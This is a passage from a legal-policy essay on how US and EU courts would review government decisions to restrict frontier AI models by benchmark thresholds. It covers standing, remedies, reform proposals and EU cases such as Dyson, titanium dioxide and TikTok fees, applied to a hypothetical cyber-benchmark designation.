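Rivals could join a case on either side. In *Diamond*, car makers that had invested heavily in electric vehicles joined to defend EPA's approval. A developer whose model scored 41 might likewise defend a threshold that delays other developers. Courts have let businesses challenge favours to their competitors since at least 1940, but they are more suspicious of a plaintiff that profits from strict regulation. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1988), the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a challenge from waste-treatment firms that wanted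 tougher rules because those rules would bring them work. A cyber-security company that asked for a lower threshold would have to distinguish that case, perhaps by relying on the broad wording in *R. J. Reynolds*.

States have a famous precedent in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Massachusetts could challenge EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because rising seas were taking its coastline. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court rejected two states' complaint that the federal government was arresting too few immigrants, and warned that federal policies often have indirect effects on state budgets. A state whose own hospitals had lost access to Model A would have a stronger argument that it can sue than one that feared the cost of future attacks.

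Public-interest groups would have the hardest time bringing a challenge, even though they may have the most serious complaint about a benchmark that understates danger. When Public Citizen challenged a federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings as too weak, the D.C. Circuit required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm, and it dismissed the case in 2008. Suppose an agency clears a model that raises each person's yearly chance of being harmed by a cyberattack from 1.0% to 1.1%. A group with 100,000 members could expect 100 more victims each year, but a court might not call an increase of 0.1 percentage points substantial. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court also refused to rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would be harmed. To estimate the increase, the group would also need a valid measure of the model's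 danger, which it accuses the agency of lacking.

Such groups could use *Diamond* to get around this obstacle. *Diamond in the Rough*, an article in Vermont Law School's environmental law journal, proposes using corporate interests to pursue environmental justice. Similarly, an AI safety group could look for a hospital whose insurer had raised its premium because officials cleared a particular model. Even a small increase would be enough of a financial loss for standing. But Dewey leaves open whether courts will be as generous to nonprofits and states as they were to fuel companies. Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Diamond*, accused the Court of favouring "moneyed interests" over ordinary citizens.

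### Reasons to settle and reasons to sue

The developer has the best case in the table but also good reasons not to bring it. The government may be its customer as well as its regulator. While Legion was suing over the June directive, Anthropic told reporters that it wanted to keep working with the government, according to Business Today (2026). Developers do sue in some cases. Anthropic had taken the Pentagon to court three months earlier, but the Pentagon had already tried to cut the company off by then, so Anthropic had less of a relationship to protect.

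Lobbying can also achieve more than a lawsuit, because a court applying *State Farm* would not choose a shorter review period for the companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts that the President dropped a planned 90-day review of frontier models after industry leaders complained that it would slow them down. The final order allowed 30 days.

A developer that challenged the test would also open its own results to dispute. To show that 47 is a fairer score than 53, it would have to submit its own runs, and the agency would ask about any it left out. The transcripts might reveal ways around the model's safeguards, or contradict what the developer had told California under SB 53. A court can seal such material, but officials who learn that it exists may be able to demand it under other laws.

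Litigation is also slow. If Model A's developer waited 17 days for an emergency order, as Anthropic did in California, it would save at most 13 of the 30 days. A full case would take far longer. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a dispute about the evidence that e-cigarette companies had to provide, the companies won an emergency stay in 2021 and lost in the Supreme Court in 2025, by which time a frontier model from 2021 would have been obsolete.

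A case can also become moot, meaning that nothing remains for the court to decide. There must be a live dispute at every stage of a case, as the U.S. Court of International Trade noted in a 2026 case about fish imports. A related challenge to federal findings on New Zealand fisheries had ended within about a week of the government issuing new findings. An AI agency could end a challenge the same way, by retesting Model A and issuing new findings. The law firm Schwabe describes another case, in which the Department of Transportation removed the race- and sex-based presumptions that contractors had challenged. The judge dismissed the suit as moot, although both the contractors and the government wanted it to continue.

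The government cannot always end a case by withdrawing the action being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), it had taken a man off the No Fly List and said it would not put him back on based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for similar reasons. A developer that kept releasing similar models could make the same argument about a withdrawn designation. Legion might have made it too, since Commerce never explained what would trigger another directive. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado observes that the dispute ended through private letters that produced no published standard.

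Trade associations avoid several of these problems, which is why they often sue as soon as an agency adopts a rule. A threshold stays in force when a new model replaces an old one, so the case is less likely to become moot. The members share the cost, and none of them has to sue its regulator in its own name. The association can challenge the benchmark with published research and keep its members' test records out of the case. If ten members each release four covered models a year, they lose 1,200 model-days annually to a month's access for each model, so even a small chance of winning may justify the expense.

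A company's partners can also affect where it can sue. R. J. Reynolds could not have gone to the Fifth Circuit by itself, but its partners from Texas and Mississippi could. Associations also consider issues beyond the immediate case. According to its *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. EPA* page, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce led a coalition urging the Supreme Court to take up the standing question, which matters to companies far outside the fuel business. Associations have had little to challenge so far because Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary framework and its threshold is secret.

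### What a court can order

A challenger suing under the APA usually asks for vacatur, which cancels the decision. If the court vacated Model A's designation, the developer could release the model without giving access. If it vacated the threshold, the agency could not designate any model until it adopted a new one.

A court may instead send a decision back for a better explanation and leave it in force meanwhile. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a uranium processor objected to its share of the commission's costs, saying that foreign competition stopped it from passing the fee on to customers. The commission had exempted universities partly because they could not pass on their fees. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the commission had not explained the difference in treatment, but left the fees in place because the commission might well be able to explain it and refunds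 would be disruptive. Judges now weigh how serious the fault is and how much disruption vacating the decision would cause.

For an AI model, the second consideration can support either side. Once a developer has released a model, and especially once it has published the weights, the government cannot recover the month it could have used to examine the model in private. But if the court leaves the designation in force, the month will run out while officials improve their reasons, and the developer will get no practical benefit from winning. A judge would probably vacate a designation that the agency's own results contradict and leave in place one that merely lacks an explanation.

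An interim stay suspends a decision until the court rules. The applicant must show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and the judge also considers the public interest. Lost sales often don't count as irreparable, though they may when the government is immune from paying damages. To overcome an official warning about cyberattacks, a developer would need to show a very clear fault in the test.

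In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed injunctions that barred the government from enforcing the President's birthright citizenship order against anyone. It held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave the federal courts, and that an injunction should go no further than the plaintiffs need. The Court expressly left open whether courts may vacate agency decisions under the APA, a separate remedy that also benefits people who never sued.

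If vacatur were unavailable, a designated developer could still solve its problem with an order protecting it alone, but its customers could not. Dvoretzky and colleagues explain that an order telling California not to enforce its car rules against fuel producers would have been useless, because the rules never applied to them. An order forbidding the agency to designate Legion would be equally useless. Legion could argue that it can get complete relief only if the developer is freed from the designation, but vacatur would be far safer for it. Judge Lin's cancellation of the Pentagon's designation in August suggests that courts are still willing to grant vacatur.

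None of these orders replaces the threshold of 50 with another number. Suppose Model A's developer wins because the agency ran the test badly, and the agency repeats it properly on 100 new tasks. If the model would solve 53% of all such tasks, and results on the tasks are independent, it has about a 76% chance of scoring at least 50 again and about a 24% chance of falling below the threshold. An agency that had never explained why it chose 50 could supply its reasons and keep the number, as the Securities and Exchange Commission kept its order after *Chenery*. A win is worth more when no better evidence exists, as with the gas-plant waste that EPA eventually removed from its leaching test, or when a new administration would rather not repeat the decision.

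For a group that thinks the threshold is too lenient, vacatur (the court cancelling the threshold) could be worse than losing the case. If the court vacated a threshold of 50, the agency might have no threshold at all for a year or more. The smelters' victory over EPA carried the same risk. The group should instead ask the court to leave the threshold in force and give the agency a deadline for a new decision.

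### Proposals for a reviewable process

After the June directive, several writers argued that Congress should create a proper procedure before the next emergency. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, asked for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Maldonado would give companies written notice, time to fix the problem and an appeal. Before restricting an American model, the government would also have to show that no open-weight or foreign model already has the same ability, which a benchmark score does not measure.

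The most extensive proposal comes from Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, who wants a statutory AI security review agency built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding. The agency would examine frontier models for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings. For an acute threat, it could hold a 72-hour emergency review, then issue a temporary order, have the evidence independently validated and produce a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline, and courts could review the result. The Center has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, so it could not do this work now.

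Rasser expects readers to doubt that anyone can evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours. He answers that the agency would only check a specific claim, such as a reported jailbreak, against results it already had. His answer is persuasive about the testing, but it does not address the objection that lawsuits would then slow urgent decisions.

The e-cigarette litigation supports that objection. The Fifth Circuit suspended the FDA's refusal of R. J. Reynolds's products, and the Supreme Court then took up the dispute over who could sue and where. If a judge suspended an order against a model that was helping criminals break into hospitals, even a week's suspension could do great harm. Officials who feared losing might also spend months perfecting a record when they ought to act.

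Filing a lawsuit does not suspend an order, so most of the risk of delay comes from interim stays, which Congress could restrict. It could forbid a stay for the first two weeks of an emergency order, send every challenge straight to one appeals court and give that court a deadline. These limits would let the government act quickly without repeating the June directive, for which Anthropic says it received only a verbal account of the evidence.

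Rasser's timetable has a gap that such a law would need to close. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under his plan a similar order could begin and end before the written determination was due, leaving a court little to review. Congress could require a short statement on the first day, which officials who had checked the claim could write in an afternoon. It would set out what the testers did, how many attempts they made and whether other models failed the same test.

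His requirement of independent validation might help a challenger more than the right to sue. Under *State Farm*, an agency can often win by explaining why it relied on an unvalidated test. If a statute made validation a condition of keeping an order in force, a judge could cancel the order because nobody had validated the test. But Congress would have to define "validated". A second laboratory that repeated a jailbreak would confirm that it works, but not that it gives an attacker anything new.

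## How European courts would review an AI threshold decision

The European Union already has much of what Rasser and other American writers want Congress to create. Its AI Act sets a public threshold, lets a developer argue that its model should be exempt from the duties the threshold triggers, and leaves the European Commission's decisions open to challenge in court. But the Act puts much of the burden of proof on the developer.

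### How the AI Act classifies a model

The developer of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangers, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Training a model with more than 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it belongs in this class. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, the underlying condition is that the model has "high impact capabilities" when judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".

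The Commission can also designate a model, with or without an alert from the scientific panel, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact under the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. As enacted, these cover the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a pass mark for benchmarks, so a developer can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

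This power exists because a training-compute threshold misses some models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through its reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so a benchmark score would support a decision more easily than in the American version of Model A's case. The Commission would have to show only that the model matches the leading models, not that a score of 53 means it can break into a hospital. Benchmarks suit that comparison because researchers build most of them to rank models.

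A model's risk becomes relevant when its developer contests the classification. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the classification stands.

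Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and reports that it solves only 20 of 100 cyber tasks. The Commission could reply that better tools might have raised the score, or that the test does not cover biological weapons. The developer then has to defend the validity of its benchmark, while the Commission can rely on the operation count.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment from six months after the decision, and only for objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A complaint that the original test was faulty would not qualify, so the developer would have to challenge the test in court.

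### Who can sue

The General Court in Luxembourg hears challenges to Commission decisions, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. A developer normally has two months to challenge a decision addressed to it, compared with six years under the American APA.

A model that passes 10^25 operations falls into the class under the Act itself, so there may be no decision to challenge. A developer that disagrees should submit its arguments to the Commission and sue if the Commission rejects them. In that lawsuit, it could also argue that a general rule the Commission relied on is unlawful.

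An AI developer's customers would find it much harder to challenge a threshold decision than in the United States. Someone who is not the addressee of a decision must usually show "direct and individual concern" to challenge it. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a clementine importer could not challenge a decision about customs duties on clementines, because anyone could go into that trade. A company like Legion LegalTech, which built its products on Anthropic's models, would fail for the same reason, since anyone can buy access to a model. Downstream users did take part in the titanium dioxide litigation, but the rule in that case concerned the labelling of products they handled, whereas the AI Act places the duties that follow from a systemic-risk classification on the model's developer.

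EU member states can sue without showing any injury, so challenging a decision would be far easier for them than for American states. If the Commission accepted a developer's weak evidence that its model was safe, a member state could ask the General Court to annul that decision.

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a dispute over that threshold suggests how courts might review one for AI. Zalando, an online fashion shop, argued that the Commission should count only people who had seen goods from outside sellers. Zalando could not identify those people among its 83 million users, so the General Court let the Commission count everyone. The *ECJ Newsletter* (2025) lists the dismissal of Zalando's challenge. An AI developer that kept poor records of its tests could lose a similar challenge for the same reason.

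### Manifest error and the Tetra Laval test

EU judges review a complex technical assessment for breaches of law and procedure and for manifest errors of assessment, but they do not redo it. To prove a manifest error, the challenger needs evidence that makes the institution's conclusion implausible, not merely doubtful.

The usual account of what judges must check comes from a merger case, *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005). Tetra Laval, the world leader in drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, the leading French maker of equipment for plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the merger because it feared that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines. The lower court cancelled the veto, and the Commission lost its appeal, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance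 ruling* (2005).

The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is factually accurate, reliable (in the courts' broad sense) and consistent. They must also check whether it contains all the information needed to assess a complex situation and can support the conclusions drawn from it. The quality of the evidence mattered especially because the Commission was predicting how a company would behave after a merger that had not happened.

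Suppose Model A took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold for the presumption, and the Commission designates it mainly because it solved 53 of 100 cyber tasks. The evidence would be accurate if the model did solve 53. The Commission's file would be incomplete if it left out any leak of the answers or the number of attempts. The score would also have to support the conclusion that Model A matches the most advanced models or has an equivalent impact.

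American judges ask similar questions under *State Farm*, but the European list is closer to a validity argument because it separates the quality of the evidence from what the evidence can prove. In practice, it does not require much more than *State Farm* does. A European court could uphold a decision based on a benchmark that specialists consider mediocre, so long as the conclusion was plausible.

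### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

In 2013 the Commission adopted a regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners that required laboratories to test each machine with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless cleaners, objected that the test favoured its competitors because cleaners with bags perform worse as the bag fills. The directive under which the Commission adopted the regulation called for information about energy consumption "during use".

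The Commission defended the test on the ground of repeatability. It said that studies by Cenelec, the European standards body for electrical goods, all concluded that only an empty container gave comparable results in different laboratories. Dyson replied that tests across several laboratories had confirmed that a dust-loaded method was reproducible. The Commission was defending the test's reliability, meaning the consistency of its results, but Dyson was also attacking its construct validity, meaning whether it measured what it was supposed to measure.

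In 2015 the General Court initially dismissed Dyson's complaint, treating it as an allegation of manifest error. Two years later the Court of Justice ruled that the General Court had misread the complaint, because Dyson was arguing that the Commission had exceeded its powers. The Commission had no discretion to disregard an essential element of the directive, however good its technical reasons.

The case went back to the EU General Court, which ruled for Dyson in *Dyson v Commission* (2018). The court held that the test had to be run with the vacuum cleaner's container filled to some level, and that the method had to produce scientifically valid results and accurate information for consumers. The Commission's test used an empty container and so failed the first condition, which meant the court did not need to decide whether a sound test with a dust-loaded container existed. If none existed,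 the court said, the Commission could have proposed a change to the directive. The court annulled the whole regulation because all the information on the label depended on the test.

Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in compensation. The EU pays only if a breach is "sufficiently serious", and in the EU General Court's *Energy consumption of cyclonic bagless vacuum cleaners* (2021), the judges found that the Commission had had legitimate doubts in 2013 about the accuracy of dust-loaded tests. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General (a member of the court who gives the judges a public opinion before they rule), considered the breach serious enough. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2024), holding that even breaking a rule that leaves no discretion can be excusable if the rule is hard to interpret or the technical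 problem is complex. Because of its doubts about the tests, the Commission did not have to pay compensation, although those doubts had not been enough to uphold the label.

The most obvious AI comparison to the empty container in *Dyson* is a cyber benchmark run on isolated machines. Both tests are easier to repeat than realistic ones, but they omit something that affects performance in use. If the AI Act required tests to reflect a model's capabilities "during use", a developer could rely on *Dyson* directly, and the Commission could not justify the benchmark by arguing that tests on a defended network give less consistent scores.

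But the Act requires only "appropriate" tools, so a court would probably leave the choice of benchmark to the Commission and review that choice for manifest error, the approach under which Dyson lost in 2015. Like the American chemical and vehicle cases, *Dyson* depended heavily on the wording of the law. Legislators who want courts to insist on realistic AI tests would have to write that requirement into the statute.

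Even then, it would be harder to apply than the rule about vacuum cleaners. Nearly every household eventually fills the dust container, so the judges knew which way the test had to change. But a hospital worker and a criminal use the same AI model with very different tools and instructions. A court would have to decide whose use counted before it could find that a benchmark did not reflect that use.

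### Titanium dioxide and the study behind a classification

The titanium dioxide litigation is a better guide to cases where a regulator has discretion but relies heavily on one test. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed classifying it as a carcinogen when inhaled, and in 2017 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee agreed that a classification was justified. In 2019 the Commission adopted a regulation that classified titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen if at least 1% of it consisted of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

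The committee had given decisive weight to one inhalation study that found lung tumours. Such a study is hard to interpret if the lungs took in so much dust that they could no longer clear it, because the overload itself may have caused the tumours. To check for overload, the committee had to estimate how much space the dust occupied:

V = m / ρ

where m is the mass of the dust and ρ its density. It used the density of individual particles. But very small particles of titanium dioxide clump together with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than the material it consists of. If the clumps were half as dense, the same mass would fill twice the space, and a study that seemed to avoid overload might have exceeded the limit.

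Manufacturers, importers, suppliers and users of titanium dioxide sued. In 2022 the General Court found a manifest error in the assessment of the study's reliability and acceptability (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019*, 2022). In *Out of balance*, Maria Weimer and Marta Morvillo argued that the judges had overstepped the limits of their review. Advocate General Ćapeta recommended overturning the judgment (Mondaq, *Titanium dioxide*).

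On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice accepted part of this criticism. It held that the General Court should not have decided for itself whether the committee's density figure was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification*, 2025). It still upheld the annulment of the classification because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account, having never examined whether clumping affected its calculation.

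Under the ruling, judges may find that experts overlooked a factor but may not decide what the experts should have concluded from it. Altius' *Titanium dioxide*, a law firm's commentary, calls this distinction subtle, because spotting an error often means engaging with the considerations that determine the right answer. For example, a judge can't call clumping a relevant factor without accepting some science about how dust behaves in a lung. The distinction still matters in practice, because the committee could have protected its classification by discussing clumping and giving a plausible reason for keeping its figure.

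Leaked answers could matter in Model A's case for the same reason clumping did. If the Commission relied on the score of 53 without checking whether the tasks had been in the training data, the developer could argue that it had ignored a factor on which the value of its main evidence depended. The Court of Justice did not object to giving one study decisive weight, so the Commission could rely on a single benchmark, but any flaw it had overlooked would then threaten the whole decision. If the Commission had searched for leaks, found three and explained why they did not matter, a court should not replace that judgement with its own. An American judge following *Ohio v. EPA* would make roughly the same distinction.

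The General Court had a second objection, which the Court of Justice did not need to consider. The law allowed the classification only if a substance had the "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, but the General Court thought the harm came from the quantity of dust that built up in the lungs. An AI developer might argue that a model is harmless by itself and becomes dangerous only with a criminal's tools and instructions. That argument would be weaker under the AI Act, because Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider the tools a model can use.

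### TikTok, Meta and the method for counting users

A regulator can also lose in court because of how it adopted a method, even if the method is sound. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for their own supervision, in proportion to their monthly users. For the 2023 fee, the Commission distrusted the platforms' own counts, which used different methods, and some companies had claimed confidentiality. To get consistent figures, it relied on two outside data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and attached a common counting method to each company's fee decision.

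In the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the judges had no objection to a common method. It served transparency and equal treatment, and the law did not oblige the Commission to prefer the platforms' figures to other information. They noted that the fee depended on each platform's users relative to the others. If a method overstates every count by the same factor c, the error disappears from platform i's share:

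c·nᵢ / (c·n₁ + … + c·nₖ) = nᵢ / (n₁ + … + nₖ)

The same error would not cancel out at a fixed threshold. A method that overstated every count by 20% would turn 40 million users into 48 million and put a platform above a 45 million threshold. Likewise, an AI benchmark that inflates all scores equally might rank models correctly but still put some of them above a pass mark of 50. The ruling therefore supports applying a threshold less strongly than it supports dividing a bill.

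The Commission lost because it put its counting method in the wrong legal form. The Digital Services Act required it to set out the detailed method for setting fees in a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers granted by a law. Before adopting one, the Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council (where member governments sit) can object before it takes effect. The Commission instead attached the counting method to individual decisions, which avoided those checks. The judges considered the method an essential part of the fee, and its wording, content and length were those of a general rule.

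The Commission argued that it would have to update a delegated act every year as counting techniques improved, and that the method relied on companies' confidential data. Both arguments failed, because the Act provided for delegated acts as the way to keep up with changing technology, and the published method did not include the confidential data.

Meta won a parallel case the same day. Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the General Court never decided whether the outside data gave a fair count. TikTok had also claimed that the method discriminated between platforms, but the judges stopped once they had found the procedural fault. If the method did discriminate, the factor c would differ between platforms and would no longer cancel out.

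The AI Act has a similar division of powers. Under Article 51, the Commission must use delegated acts to change the compute threshold or supplement the benchmarks and indicators. If the Commission designated Model A under a rule that every model scoring at least 50 qualifies, and that rule appeared only in an annex to the decision, the developer could cite *TikTok*. The Commission would answer that Annex XIII already lets it consider benchmark results when it designates a particular model, and that the AI Act does not require a "detailed methodology" as the law on platform fees did. That answer would be convincing for a one-off assessment combining several kinds of evidence, but much less so if the Commission applied the same test and pass mark to ten developers.

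Delegated acts take months to adopt, and people keep finding better ways to draw out what models can do. The Commission could therefore put the stable parts of the method in the act, such as how it chooses tasks, counts attempts and handles leaked answers, and leave out the live tasks. There is a good chance this would be enough, because the court required "sufficiently detailed elements" of the method rather than every item of data.

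### How the European approach differs from the American one

European courts are strictest about the limits and form of the Commission's power. The challenges in *Dyson* and *TikTok* both succeeded without any finding that the regulator's technical choice was unreasonable. American judges have moved in this direction since *Loper Bright*, because they now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. But in the earlier *Edison Electric* case, the D.C. Circuit accepted the idea of a single leaching test for all wastes, although the statute required accurate prediction. It sent the test's use on mineral waste back to EPA only because the agency had not shown that the test was rationally related to that waste. The judges in *Dyson* would probably have read the accuracy requirement more strictly.

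A secret threshold like the NSA's would also be hard to defend before the EU courts in Luxembourg. EU law requires an institution to hear a company before taking an individual decision against it, and to give reasons for the decision. The Commission could keep live tasks confidential, but if it withheld both the threshold and the basis of the score, neither the developer nor the judges could check the designation. The court would have more power if the Commission fined a developer for breaching its duties, because the AI Act lets the court cancel the fine or change its amount.

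Since the 2025 titanium dioxide ruling, European judges reviewing scientific judgements have had to leave the choice between defensible technical views to the regulator, much as US judges do under *State Farm*. If the Commission explained why tasks on isolated machines were good enough to compare Model A with the leading models, a developer would struggle to overturn that explanation in either system.

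The narrow rules on who can sue protect the Commission in many other cases. Competitors, customers and safety groups may never get a court to consider whether a decision is valid, and a developer that misses the two-month deadline normally loses its chance to challenge the decision too.

A developer that wins in court can also gain less than it expects. Dyson waited five years, from October 2013 to November 2018, to win its case. Suing does not suspend a decision, and EU judges rarely grant a suspension when the only harm is financial. In TikTok's case, the court cancelled the fee decision but kept its effects in place until the Commission corrected the fault, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final. Immediate refunds to TikTok and other platforms could have left the Commission without money for supervision, and the judges had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. If the Commission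 had put its benchmark for Model A in the wrong document, a court might similarly keep the safety duties in force until after the developer had stopped selling the model.
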